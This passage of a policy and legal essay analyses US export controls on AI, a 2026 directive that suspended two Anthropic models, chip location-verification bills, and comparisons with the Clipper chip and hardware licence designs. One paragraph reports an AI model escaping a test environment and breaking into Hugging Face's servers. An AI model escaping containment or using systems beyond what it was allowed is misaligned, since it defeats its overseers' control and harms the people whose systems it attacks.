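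Mark and Scher expect that the government could require approval before a company releases a finished model. But if it tried to classify AI research, it would face the strictest form of the prior restraint rule and would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The government would therefore find it much harder to block a paper describing a cheaper training method than a model trained with that method.

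They write that Bernstein's appeals court refused to protect object code, but Fletcher expressly left the matter open. This weakens the case against protecting weights, which relies heavily on the comparison with object code. Still, Fletcher's reasoning as a whole favours Rozenshtein over Paradis. Her conclusion rested on evidence that specialists read and write source code to communicate with each other, and nobody has comparable evidence about weights. Bernstein alone will not establish Paradis's position. The courts would also have to extend the newer cases about editorial choice, which they might do.

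### The Fable and Mythos directive

The closest thing to a modern test came on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable has more safeguards and is meant for general use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the requirement applied worldwide, and even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Officials feared that people could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

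The company said the faults at issue were minor and also found in other models. It did not deny that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it wanted this done through a process set out in law, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June a second letter allowed selected "trusted partners" to use Mythos. Four days later Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (Cybersecurity News, 2026).

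Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that Anthropic got its models back and agreed to give federal reviewers its most advanced models before release, and to work on a shared scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The arrangement resembles those that software companies negotiated informally with the NSA in the 1990s.

Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, by which Commerce privately tells a company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific customers in China. It had never before sent one that covered all foreigners.

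The letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown thought the worry about those services had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but it found no precedent for applying a rule about named countries worldwide. It also noted that controlled "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and that the letter did not identify the item.

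An even more basic problem was whether anyone had exported anything. When the government treated posting encryption software online as an export in 1996, it could at least argue that a foreigner who downloaded the file ended up with a copy. Fable's users send text to a data centre and get text back, but they never receive the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the department power over remote access to controlled items, which would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

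The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had represented Bernstein, objected that the directive raised the "same constitutional and speech concerns as older efforts to restrict encryption". It argued that people need access to good software tools to speak freely, and that export controls invite abuse when one official can impose them without clear standards. It also thought Mythos was no more dangerous than rival models, which faced only voluntary testing. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since refusing to let it use the company's models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and EFF suspected that the directive might be another punishment. Still, EFF granted that AI models raise new questions and that real risks might justify limited rules.

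EFF's point about standards is stronger than its point about speech. Under the directive, one department decided, published no criteria and then chose who would be exempt, which are the features that troubled Fletcher in 1999. Under her reasoning, those features make a rule unconstitutional only if it restricts speech, and nobody has established that access to a model counts as speech. Users may have a better claim than developers who publish weights. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people create with a language model, as an extension of the user's own speech, and the Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information. An American who lost access to Fable could try to build a case on both grounds.

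The lawsuit that might have tested the directive relied mainly on arguments other than free speech. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes the company's claims that it had a contractual right to the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control and emergency-powers laws. Bernstein had made a similar argument about emergency powers in 1997 and lost on it.

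Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the real issue was whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question. As in 1999, the government changed its position before a court could make a lasting ruling, and it remains free to send another such letter.

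### What the argument does for chips

A company that sells a chip is not publishing anything. Mark and Scher put AI hardware entirely outside the First Amendment, and the encryption cases support that view. The trial judge in Junger's case compared software to encryption hardware because he took for granted that the government could license the hardware. Fletcher, who was far more sympathetic to programmers, also assumed that controls on encryption hardware would continue.

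Chips help people speak, as printing presses and buildings do. Fletcher discussed a Supreme Court example of a newspaper that needs a building permit for its printing plant. If a hostile official used the permit to punish the newspaper, the newspaper could sue over that abuse. But it could not have the whole permit system struck down as censorship, because most building permits have nothing to do with speech. A licence to export AI chips looks much more like a building permit than a licence to publish Snuffle.

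Commerce's newest controls take advantage of this. BIS (2026) announced that the department's November 2026 rule on data centres abroad is meant to stop companies from avoiding the limits on chip shipments by renting computing power there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Because the licence applies to the chip and how its owner uses it, officials do not have to argue that a customer's remote session is itself an export, which was the weak point of the June letter.

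The speech argument is more useful against a rule that depends on what a chip computes. Suppose Congress required chips to block any training run above a certain size unless the developer had a licence. The rule would apply to hardware, but its purpose would be to control who may create a large language model. Paradis argues that laws aimed at the size of language models should face strict scrutiny, and a developer could argue that the same standard applies when the limit is built into the chip. If officials could grant or refuse the licence as they pleased, Fletcher's objections to unlimited discretion would also apply. Rozenshtein would presumably answer that training a model is conduct, whatever the model's size. A rule that blocked particular kinds of content would be much harder to defend than one that limited the number of operations.

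Chip makers might also object that requiring them to write the firmware is compelled speech. Fletcher mentioned in passing that limits on encryption could affect the right not to speak. In the San Bernardino iPhone case, Apple argued that an order to write software for the FBI would be compelled speech, but the case ended without a ruling. The argument seems weak for a chip, since firmware that reports a location to a server is almost purely functional, and governments routinely require manufacturers to build in safety features that contain software.

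Some states have tried to protect computing directly, without calling it speech. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which became law in 2025, covers government restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes. Such restrictions must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, which is close to the test that Paradis wants for language models. A Montana resident could challenge a state limit on AI hardware without having to argue that weights or chips express anything. But because federal law overrides conflicting state law, the Act could not stop the Commerce Department from licensing exports, or Congress from requiring a location check in every advanced chip. A location check works the same way whatever the chip is computing, so a challenge on speech grounds would be weak, and opponents of the check have had to rely on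 objections about security and trust instead.

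## Chip location checks and whether they repeat Clipper

Critics of location checks call them a second Clipper chip and predict that the checks would weaken security and drive away foreign customers. How far the comparison holds depends on how the check works, and some versions would not involve the AI chip.

### How to find out where a chip is

The simplest method is to send an inspector to the data centre where the buyer promised to install the chips and count them. This works even if the building has no internet connection, but it shows only where the chips were that day. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the bill now in Congress calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require any of them to be unannounced, so a dishonest owner could hide the evidence before the inspectors arrived. Rehman wants the bill to be stricter and admits to having no legal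 background, though this point doesn't require legal expertise.

Another method relies on companies to attest periodically that they can account for all their chips. This suits a large American cloud provider that runs its own data centres abroad and has a lot to lose by lying. It is much less useful with an unknown reseller, who may be a front for someone else.

The third method, ping-based verification, uses a signal's travel time. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other device has and sends it back. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took.

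Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, and no reply can come back along a fibre faster than that. So:

maximum distance = (200,000 km per second × round-trip time) ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds (0.01 seconds), the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km through fibre there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. If that equipment took up 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the cable would be only 600 km long. But the server cannot measure this delay separately, so it can rule out only places more than 1,000 km away. A cautious official might allow 1,500 km, since radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fibre.

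Suppose the server is in Singapore, where the buyer has permission to use the chip. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away, but the chip could still be in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta. Ruling out China may be enough for an export official. A server in Hanoi, little more than 100 km from the Chinese border, would need a reply within about a millisecond to do the same.

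Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). For that, the chip's reply would have to arrive within 0.8 milliseconds, so the server would have to be in the same region. This may be achievable around the main data centre hubs, but doing it everywhere would take a lot of servers.

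A fast reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow one does not show that it is far, because the network may have been busy. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports a further worry that smugglers could fool the check with relays or artificial delays, especially if a state that controls its own networks helped them. But a delay cannot make a chip seem nearer than it is, and a relay cannot sign the number without the chip's key. The worry is more serious if the method estimates a position from typical delays, or if someone extracts a chip's key.

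A more ordinary problem is that chips may not reply to a location check for legitimate reasons. Many data centres sit behind firewalls or have no outside connection, and the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. CSIS therefore warns that officials could not treat a missing reply as proof of smuggling.

The exchange reveals which chip replied and roughly how far away it is. It doesn't involve the data in the chip's memory or the model the chip is running, so it reveals nothing about them. It also doesn't reveal who is using the chip. In CSIS's example, a chip in Singapore might be used by an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

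The method would be cheap compared with designing a leading AI chip, which costs more than $500 million. CSIS cites estimates of under $1 million for the firmware update and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of 100 to 500 servers, or $25,000 per server each year. The network does not yet exist, and CSIS expects that building it would take a lot of international coordination.

### The Chip Security Act

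Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan and seven co-sponsors from both parties followed on 15 May with the House version, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Exporters would have had to add location verification to advanced AI chips within 180 days. CSIS objected that major changes to a chip usually take two to three years.

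On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve a rewritten version that doubled the deadline to a year (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). On 28 June Huizenga offered a similar text as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every data-centre AI chip that leaves the United States, but it could choose the mechanism. The options include site audits, company attestations, timed signals and anything else that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a country under an American arms embargo or to another country the department names. The rules could differ by region and company. For example, Commerce could accept an attestation from an American cloud provider in Germany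 but insist on timed signals from a new reseller in Malaysia. An attestation counts only if the company keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

Commerce would have 210 days to recommend mechanisms to Congress, 270 days to publish draft rules and a year to bring the final rules into force. Within two years it would also have to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent tampering, and estimate what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. It could make the stronger ones compulsory up to two years after that. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first checks might not be compulsory until December 2027, and the stronger ones until about the end of 2030. Rehman suspects chip companies lobbied for the longer deadlines.

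The requirements also became looser between March and June. The committee's version, as Rehman quotes it, called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable" and for final rules requiring companies to report any chip whose location they could not confirm. Huizenga's June text requires only the verification that Commerce itself recommends, and the final rules "may" include a reporting duty. Depending on its view of the policy, Commerce could therefore satisfy the law with little more than annual declarations or build a worldwide tracking system.

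The amendment also deals with foreign competition, which did much to undermine the encryption controls. Commerce would have to compare foreign chips with American ones every year. It could waive the requirements if enough uncontrolled foreign chips were on the market and the checks unduly burdened American companies. President Clinton's 1996 order on encryption, by contrast, allowed controls to stay even where comparable foreign products were available.

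Location checks would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would require ten more employees and cost $12 million through 2031. Clipper's key escrow system would have cost more than that every year, mainly because the government would have run it, whereas chip companies and their customers would do most of the work of location checks.

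The law would not order Commerce to require a kill switch, which lets someone disable a chip remotely, but it would not forbid the department to require one under some other power. "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which stops a device from working outside a permitted area), or one that would meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity. Another line in the same list leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. Supporters often describe the kill switch clause as a ban, and Congress could make it one by writing that the Secretary may not require a kill switch.

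### The defence bill

Few bills on chips would pass on their own, so their sponsors have tried to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported on 15 July 2026 that the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act and two others. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines that make them.

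The Chinese embassy condemned all three. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains and told the United States to stop politicising trade, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The statement was about commerce, and the passages Chow quotes do not raise the fear of back doors that Chinese regulators had emphasised a year earlier.

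Tim Scott of South Carolina, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, withheld his support for the three measures until 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure that stays in it is very likely to become law.

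As of 4 December, the negotiators had not released the final text but were expected to within days. Faisal describes the chip security part as a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that Commerce will still have a choice. The deadlines and the wording on kill switches could differ from the June text.

### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia argued in an August 2025 post that if outsiders can operate a control inside a chip, an attacker who learns how gets the same power over every chip with that control, whatever anyone's intentions. Nvidia's processors are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres, so a single flaw could do damage in many places at once. Engineers normally protect systems with several layers of defence so that no single failure is fatal. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in computer processors,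 companies and governments hurried to fix them, and Nvidia sees no sense in a law that would deliberately add new flaws.

A control built into the hardware is also permanent. Nvidia compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case he decides the owner shouldn't be driving. On this view, Clipper failed because it created a central weakness and because people stopped trusting products once they knew the government could access them.

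This is a good argument against kill switches, and it applies with some force to chips that need a remote licence to keep working, but its history is less reliable. Nvidia writes that researchers found flaws in Clipper that could let malicious people tamper with the software. Clipper's best-known flaw, however, let users escape the government's access and did not help criminals listen to anyone else's calls. The danger from outsiders came mainly from the stored keys, and a location check does not need a store of keys that decrypt anything. Someone who stole a chip's signing key could lie about where the chip was, but could not use the key to read the owner's data.

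Part of the objection still applies, because a location check adds code that answers requests from the network, and attackers may find a flaw in it. CSIS makes the same point about chips that "call home". The added risk depends on how much the chip already communicates with outside servers, and many data-centre chips already send measurements to their operators continuously.

### China's summons and the loss of trust

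Nvidia wrote its post after the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company in July 2025 to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could be used to track their users or could be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had any back door. Weeks earlier, the Trump administration had decided to let the company sell the H20 in China again.

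Congress had not required location checks at that point, so talk of adding them to future chips was enough to cast suspicion on chips Nvidia was already selling. That supports the warning about trust. It also suggests that dropping the bill would not end the suspicion, because Beijing wants customers to buy Chinese chips and so has a reason to encourage it.

CSIS treats the summons as a preview of what could happen in friendlier countries. It says Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter, partly because they worry about American control through its software. Chips with built-in enforcement might similarly push buyers towards suppliers in Europe or Israel that seem more neutral, even if their products were no better. CSIS calls the parallel with Clipper "striking" and says Clipper also let foreign companies advertise their products as more private.

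The evidence from the 1990s only partly supports the claim that suspected back doors reduce American exports. Foreign competitors used talk of back doors against American encryption in general, and chip makers have good reason to fear the same treatment. But the best-documented lost sales came from export limits on key length, and Clipper sold so few units that its direct effect on exports is hard to find. American chip makers already face the equivalent of the key-length limits, because they may not sell their best chips to China.

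CSIS prefers voluntary verification, with easier access to chips for companies that take part. It also wants more staff for the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, and wants NIST to test the technology before Congress makes it compulsory. Similar testing would have helped Clipper's sponsors too.

### The Center for AI Safety's reply

The Center for AI Safety answered the comparison with Clipper directly, in a reply written about a 2025 draft of the bill. It makes three main distinctions:

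- **Software.** Clipper required a new chip, whereas companies could add timed signals to existing AI chips with an update.
- **Content.** Clipper existed to let the government listen to conversations, but a location check gives nobody access to what a chip is computing.
- **Openness.** The government kept Clipper's cipher secret and held the keys. Under the bill, companies would run the checks themselves and notify officials only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

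It adds that chip operators already collect more revealing information than a rough location, such as records of power use that can show when a company is training a model. It also says that working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips, and that Nvidia has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

The simplest version of the Clipper comparison fails on the distinction about content, because knowing that a chip is within 80 km of Singapore is nothing like listening to a telephone call. The distinction about software is also mostly right, and the June text does not direct Commerce to demand physical changes to chips.

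The claim about company control is weaker. The June text would let Commerce itself verify the location of exported chips and keep a central record of each chip's location and user. Commerce could also require anyone involved in designing, selling or distributing a chip to supply information for that record. If the final law keeps these powers, companies would not be the only ones to hold the data.

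The Center for AI Safety also quotes Nvidia as accepting that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The quotation leaves out the first word of Nvidia's sentence, "optional". Nvidia was defending features that owners can turn off, such as "find my phone". A check required by law is not optional in that sense, and would do little to stop smugglers if it were. Owners might still control the software, but only if switching it off had consequences, such as a visit from an inspector.

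### What Nvidia has done since

Nvidia has moved much closer to location checks since the post. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but declined to discuss whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Three months later the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

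Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, gave a different account in November 2026. He told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the story, according to Newsroom America. Foster wants the bill to pass and is describing private conversations, so his word alone would not prove much, but Nvidia's own product also supports his account.

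On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. These are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool will let them prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The company will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

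The announcement came the day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress about how some of the company's most advanced chips had reached China. Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. At a hearing that week, Senator Jim Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill of his on chip exports and now claimed to support it. Huang did not recall a remark that Banks attributed to him.

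Nvidia's interests help explain both positions. In 2025 it wanted to keep selling in China, where a rumour of tracking could drive customers away. By late 2026 it had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips. Congress was now its bigger problem. A company in that position would rather supply its own tool than have the government design one.

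Fleet Intelligence reports on chips and, as far as Nvidia has described it, does not disable them, so it is consistent with what Nvidia wrote about kill switches. But it undercuts the broader arguments that opponents base on that post. Nvidia had defended monitoring software that customers use with their "knowledge and consent". A neocloud in Malaysia will know about Fleet Intelligence, but it will have to consent if it wants to keep buying from the dominant supplier. Nvidia evidently thinks it can impose a location check on foreign customers without wrecking their security or its own business.

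### Clipper and location checks compared

The table compares Clipper with a timed-signal check under the June 2026 text, since site audits and attestations have no real counterpart in Clipper.

| | Clipper | Location check |
|---|---|---|
| What it discloses | The content of calls, once officials have the device key | Which chip replied and its rough location, but no data or models |
| Who holds the information | Two federal agencies, each with one part of every key | Companies at first, but Commerce may keep a central record |
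| Is it compulsory? | No, though the government used purchases and export rules to promote it | Yes, for exported data-centre chips, if Commerce chooses this method |
| Is the design public? | The cipher was secret until 1998, and so were details of the chip | Undecided; the public may comment on the rules, but companies need not publish their code |
| Can engineers update it? | Not in chips already sold | Yes, if it is in software or firmware |

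Location checks expose far less of users' content than Clipper did, and engineers could fix flaws in them after the chips are sold. But Clipper was less coercive, because an American who distrusted it could buy a different telephone, whereas a foreign company that needs Nvidia's best chips could not avoid the checks.

The government can still decide how open the design is. Clipper's escrow depended on a secret cipher, but a timing check needs no secret design. Its security depends on the chip's secret key and the speed of light, so companies could publish the code and let customers confirm that it sends only a signed reply. That would address much of the suspicion about back doors, at least among people open to persuasion. The June text asks Commerce to consult security and privacy experts, but requiring publication would be better.

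### How the purpose could grow

The most durable objection to Clipper concerns what the government might do later. Many opponents feared that a ban on other encryption would follow. Location checks raise a similar concern, and several expansions would need no new law. Commerce could add countries to the list of forbidden destinations, or replace attestations with timed signals and later with something stronger. The study of stronger mechanisms would already have to cover ways to prevent "unauthorized use", which could mean much more than smuggling. CSIS understood the second stage of the 2025 bill to include possible limits on how well a diverted chip works.

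Some supporters already have further uses in mind. Rehman wants Commerce's record of chips and users to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future international treaty on AI. That may be a good idea, but Senator Elizabeth Warren wasn't describing it when she said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Someone who supports tagging to catch smugglers might reasonably want a separate vote before the same record is used to limit how much AI anybody may train.

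This worry is stronger because a location check can be updated. The government could order new functions added to a chip that accepts firmware updates, whereas a Clipper telephone that left the factory in 1994 could not be given new functions or have its faults fixed. Nvidia can already send such updates without the Chip Security Act. The law would establish that Washington may tell the company to use that ability for enforcement, and a later administration could ask for more.

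Several obstacles limit how far this could go unnoticed. Commerce would have to publish draft rules and report to Congress each year on any stronger mechanisms, although parts of the reports could be secret. The main requirement applies only to exports, so extending it to chips inside the United States would take another law or a very bold reading of an existing one. Turning a location check into a kill switch would also mean writing new software and getting owners to install it, and they would likely notice and resist. These obstacles are real, but most are political or procedural, and the cypherpunks argued against Clipper that such safeguards last only as long as the people in charge want to keep them.

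## What decentralists conclude, and chip designs that try to meet their conditions

Decentralists draw different conclusions from Clipper. Some think nobody should build a way to control computers remotely, because whoever has it will eventually lose it to a government or a thief, or find new uses for it. Others object mainly to who held Clipper's keys and on what terms. They would accept a limit on AI chips if nobody could use it alone, in secret, or against one person.

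### The case against any switch

In July 2026 Reuters published a diplomatic cable in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly asked diplomats to play down fears of AI kill switches, because other countries were abandoning American models. Peter Van Valkenburgh, Neeraj Agrawal and Laz Pieper replied in the Coin Center newsletter that it would be even better not to have a kill switch.

Decentralists accept that open technology will help criminals as well as dissidents, but they think people are so fallible that concentrated power is the greater danger. They want the law to punish harmful conduct rather than give governments or companies advance control over everyone's tools. They would therefore object even to a perfectly secure switch, though it would resolve Nvidia's complaint about single points of failure. The weakness in their position is that punishment is a poor remedy for a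 harm too large to undo.

Events have given the decentralists some support. In June 2026 one official restricted two of Anthropic's models worldwide by letter, and Coin Center says global companies do not want to depend on models that the White House can take away. On the risk of theft, Discourse Magazine points to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that exploited the wiretap access built into AT&T's and Verizon's networks. Salt Typhoon is better evidence of this risk than Clipper, because nobody is known to have stolen keys from Clipper's escrow agents.

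Decentralists fear that chip controls would be put to new uses, and a CNAS document that favours such controls supports this fear. CNAS asks readers to imagine new export rules reaching chips "through a simple software update". It adds that the government could require the features in the most powerful chips without using them immediately. CNAS presents this flexibility as an advantage, but to a decentralist it means that officials could keep changing the rules after a single public debate about the hardware.

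Coin Center also cites an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. When Hugging Face investigated, the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. The incident concerns safeguards in models rather than limits in chips, but it is a good example of a restriction that hindered the victim.

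Opponents have used similar arguments against the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. It would let the federal cybersecurity agency CISA order leading AI companies to build mechanisms to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* calls this a back door but grants that the analogy is limited, because Clipper threatened confidentiality and a kill switch threatens availability.

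Stolen Clipper keys would have permanently exposed recorded calls, whereas someone who took over a kill switch could stop machines until their owners regained control. A shutdown might be easier to reverse, but it could be far more dangerous if power grids or banks relied on those machines. The article also describes the Chip Security Act as a kill-switch mandate, which overstates what the June text would require.

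Some people who argue against central control also profit from that argument. The Defiant reported that the token of Bittensor, a decentralised AI network, rose as much as 30% in the 12 hours after Anthropic's shutdown, though it later lost much of the gain. The asset manager Grayscale told its clients that the shutdown demonstrated central control over advanced AI, and pointed to Bittensor as an alternative.

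### Emergency brakes in cryptocurrency

Rejecting every switch is hard to reconcile with how some cryptocurrency projects operate. Lido, which runs on Ethereum, has a group of five people, any three of whom can sign to halt transfers of one of its tokens to other blockchains in an emergency. Lido's *Emergency Brakes* lists the signers by name or pseudonym, with the address each one signs from, so anyone can check who used the power.

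These powers are controversial among decentralists too. In 2026 the use of an emergency power on Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, divided the community. Defenders called it a textbook use of a control that Arbitrum had publicly disclosed. Critics said it proved that the network's decentralisation was "marketing copy stretched over a multisig" (an account that needs several people's signatures). *The Bounded Authority Problem*, by jemhs, says both sides were partly right.

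*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) classifies emergency powers by their scope and by who holds them, then weighs the drawbacks of keeping centralised power on standby against the "blast radius", roughly how much an intervention affects. Freezing only a thief's account spares everyone else, but somebody has to be trusted to choose the account. A power that can only freeze the whole system leaves less room for favouritism but harms far more bystanders. Designers of AI chip limits face the same trade-off.

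Lido's users also chose a system with a brake, and they can take their money elsewhere. A company that needs the best AI chips has much less choice, so it has reason to ask for stricter terms.

### Conditions that follow from Clipper's faults

| Condition | Clipper's fault |
|---|---|
| The design is public | The cipher was secret, and Blaze tested the escrow mechanism only after production had begun |
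| No single body holds the power | Both escrow agencies belonged to the executive branch |
| Nobody can single out one user | The agencies released keys device by device |
| The control gives no access to content | A device key opened every call the device made |
| The purpose is narrow | Officials at first declined to rule out limits on other encryption |
| The power has an end date | A device key never expired, and neither did the escrow arrangement |

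Better engineering could not have made Clipper meet all six conditions. A wiretap is useful to the police only if it lets them hear a particular suspect's words, so a version that could neither single anyone out nor reveal content would have been useless to them. An emergency limit on how much computing the world does requires neither singling people out nor revealing content. Someone can therefore consistently reject every form of key escrow and still accept some limit on chips.

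### A licence for each chip

CNAS's operating licence is the simplest of the three designs. A chip stops working once its licence lapses. The manufacturer or a regulator issues each licence for one particular chip. The security module that checks the licence also blocks the chip if its firmware is out of date.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains that sending a "stop" command to disable a chip would fail because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the command. A chip that needs regular permission to run stops even if the owner blocks all communication with it. But it also stops if the licensing office fails to send permission, so honest customers would lose the use of their chips if the office lost its records or closed.

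CNAS says a licence would be useful if the owner obtained the chip in breach of an export agreement or the user refuses a legally required check. In both cases, officials want to stop one owner's chips and leave everyone else's running, so the design deliberately fails the condition against singling out users. It also lets a single body issue the licences. It does well on the condition about content, because the module needs to check only whether the licence and firmware are current.

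The mechanism's purpose could easily grow. CNAS proposes using it first for export controls and later to enforce international agreements on training large models. It would apply the mechanism mainly to data-centre chips, but says limited versions might be useful on consumer graphics chips if those come under export control. The State Department's encryption licences gave officials leverage before a sale, and a renewable chip licence would extend that leverage over the life of the product.

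A serious argument for accepting this is that an official who can disable a smuggler's chips has less reason to ban sales to an entire country. CNAS expects such precise controls to do less harm to American companies than broad ones. These benefits require a system that can single people out.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and colleagues describe a more ambitious design, which they call flexHEG, meant to let rival governments check each other's use of AI chips without seeing each other's secrets. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work, and one of the four authors, Onni Aarne, also co-wrote the CNAS report.

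1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure, together with a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through it.
2. As the chip works, the guarantee processor signs receipts that record what the chip did.
3. Guarantee processors on different chips combine their receipts into a simpler claim. Suppose three chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 units of computation to training a model. The combined receipt can show that the total was under 10, without revealing that it was 9 or which chip did what.
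4. The owner gives the claim to whoever asked for it, such as a regulator or a foreign government.
5. If the device also has rules to enforce, the guarantee processor blocks any work that would break them, for example a training run above a certain size.

If sensors detect someone breaking into the enclosure, a system erases the chip's secret signing key. It could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this system apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

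The design would be fully open source, which meets the first condition better than Clipper could. Whether it meets most of the other conditions depends on how it is configured. For example, the power to set the rules could belong to the chip's owner alone, to a large group of states, or to anyone in between.

In the mildest configuration, the device only verifies claims and cannot stop anything. In a stronger one, the "binding commitment", owners lock their own chips to a rule for a fixed period and cannot undo it early. Others can check that the commitment is real. Two governments that distrust each other could take turns committing a few chips at a time. The binding commitment comes closest to what a decentralist might accept, because the owner agrees to the limit and it expires.

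At the other end, the device could refuse to run without a licence, which would make it as much of an off switch as CNAS's module. Petrie and colleagues suggest softening this with a "bill of rights", a basic set of computations the chip would always allow. It might cover small clusters of chips, or particular models that officials approved as safe. But nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction, so a loophole in the guaranteed set might stay open permanently.

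David Dalrymple, who came up with flexHEG, originally had in mind a chip much closer to the decentralists' ideal. It would enforce agreed rules entirely by itself and report nothing, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The rules would also restrict future rules, so that no later update could add surveillance.

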